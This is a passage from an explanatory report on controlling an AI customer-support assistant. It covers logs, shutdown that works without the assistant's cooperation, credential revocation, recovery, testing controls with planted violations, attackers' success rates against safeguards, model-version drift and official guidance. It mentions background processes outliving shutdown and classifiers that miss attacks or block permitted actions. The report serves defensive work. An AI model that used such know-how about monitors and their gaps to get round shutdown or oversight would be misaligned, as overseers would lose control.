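The hashes can't prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it or reveal an action that was never logged. Because Microsoft's toolkit logs attempts rather than outcomes, the support company also needs records from the mail server and the payment system. Customer data could also leak from the log, so it should contain case numbers instead of full emails where possible. The log prevents harm only if someone reads it. With the refund cap above, checking the records daily instead of every three days cuts the maximum loss by two-thirds.

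Shutdown has to work without the assistant's cooperation. The company should stop the harness and also revoke the assistant's credentials at the database, the mail server and the payment system, because scheduled jobs and programs that the harness started earlier may keep running and using those credentials. Some shutdowns can be automatic. Anthropic's classifier stops Claude Code after three denials in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present. Someone could provoke denials to interrupt the service, so the support desk needs a way to work without the assistant.

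For recovery, Microsoft recommends giving each step of a longer task a compensating action that reverses it. For a wrong refund, that might be a correction to the customer's account. The action only repairs the result of the original fault, so despite its name it is not a compensating control for that fault. Backups cover changes that have no reverse step, provided that the assistant's credentials can't alter the backups and staff have practised restoring them. After a disclosure, the company can only tell the people affected, ask the recipient to delete the message and change any password or code it contained.

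### Testing a control by its effects

The company can test a control by running the same set of tasks with and without it. The set should include both tasks with planted violations and ordinary work. For the rule on customer emails, the test might add fake customers with distinctive details to the database, then check for those details in messages that reach a test mailbox. The mailbox is better evidence than the layer's log, because the log omits any email that bypassed the layer. The company should also count the ordinary tasks the assistant completes in each run, to measure how much legitimate work the control stops.

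It should then repeat the test with all the controls switched on. The controls' separate miss rates don't predict their joint miss rate unless the company knows how the misses are correlated, and one control may change what another receives. Establishing a low miss rate also takes many trials. If the system stops all of 300 planted violations, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 1%, provided the trials are independent and resemble real violations. Yang's five layers together missed two of 560, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

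These figures hold only for the attackers tested. The strongest of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards let through 3% of one automated attacker's attacks and 19% of another's, though the second had far less computing time. A company that faces deliberate attacks should therefore pay for testers who can adapt to its defences.

The company also has to repeat the tests whenever a component changes, and it may not know when that happens. Yang requested one version of a model, but the provider used a different version for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the version name returned with each call. Results can differ widely between versions. One version of Claude Sonnet missed 21 of the 560 violations, while a newer one missed 95. Changing only the test conditions also raised one model's false alarms from 6 to 76 of 379 permitted actions. The support company should record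 the version name for every call and rerun its tests when the name changes.

Improvements to a control also need testing. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks found by Apollo Research, an outside safety company, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate test set, but it began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. A company that tests only the newly fixed cases wouldn't notice this loss, so it should also retest the cases its classifier already caught.

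### What official guidance requires

Official documents can help a company choose controls, but several of those written for AI are unfinished, and few specify how much evidence is enough.

| Document | Status | What it asks of the company |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | A web resource that OWASP keeps revising | Risk analysis, security tests and continuous validation |
| NIST SP 800-53, the general catalogue of controls | Final since 2020 | Select controls, with a companion guide on how to assess them |
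| NIST's control overlays for AI | In development | Adapt controls from the catalogue to AI systems |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Draft | Apply NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI |
| *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, led by the UK and US cyber agencies | Final since 2023, voluntary | Evaluate security before release |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, led by the US NSA | Final since 2024, voluntary | Evaluate the system fully again after a model change |

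OWASP's *General controls* comes closest to asking for proof of results. It says that newer regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, can be based on outcomes, while an older standard like ISO 27001 focuses on controls. Companies therefore need a process for showing that they have sufficiently reduced the risks. But much of the page maps its advice to existing standards and notes how fully each one covers a topic. This mapping helps a company find missing controls but doesn't show whether its own controls work.

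NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a complete set of controls and guidance made by adapting a standard baseline. NIST has proposed one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, which would suit the support assistant better than the general catalogue. But the document it offers for download is an annotated outline for predictive AI. NIST also says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the overlays' suggestions as they like.

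The Cyber AI Profile is further along but not final. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. In August, NIST published a final report on a workshop about the profile, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), and its page still listed the profile itself as a draft. A supplier that cites these documents to claim it complies with a finished Cyber AI Profile is mistaken.

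The two guides from the national cyber agencies are final, but they predate most of today's agents and barely cover tool calls. Their advice to test before release and after each model change is still sound. The payment-card standard is stricter than either guide because it requires the company to record how it tested a substitute control and requires a yearly review by an assessor. Under NIST's companion guide to SP 800-53, assessors should also examine documents, interview staff and test the controls.

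Mapping a control to a standard is not evidence that the control works. The support company could list its database tokens under AC-6, the "least privilege" control in SP 800-53, even if each token opened every customer's record. To test the control, someone has to request Mr Lind's record with the token issued for Ms Okafor's case and check that the database refuses.
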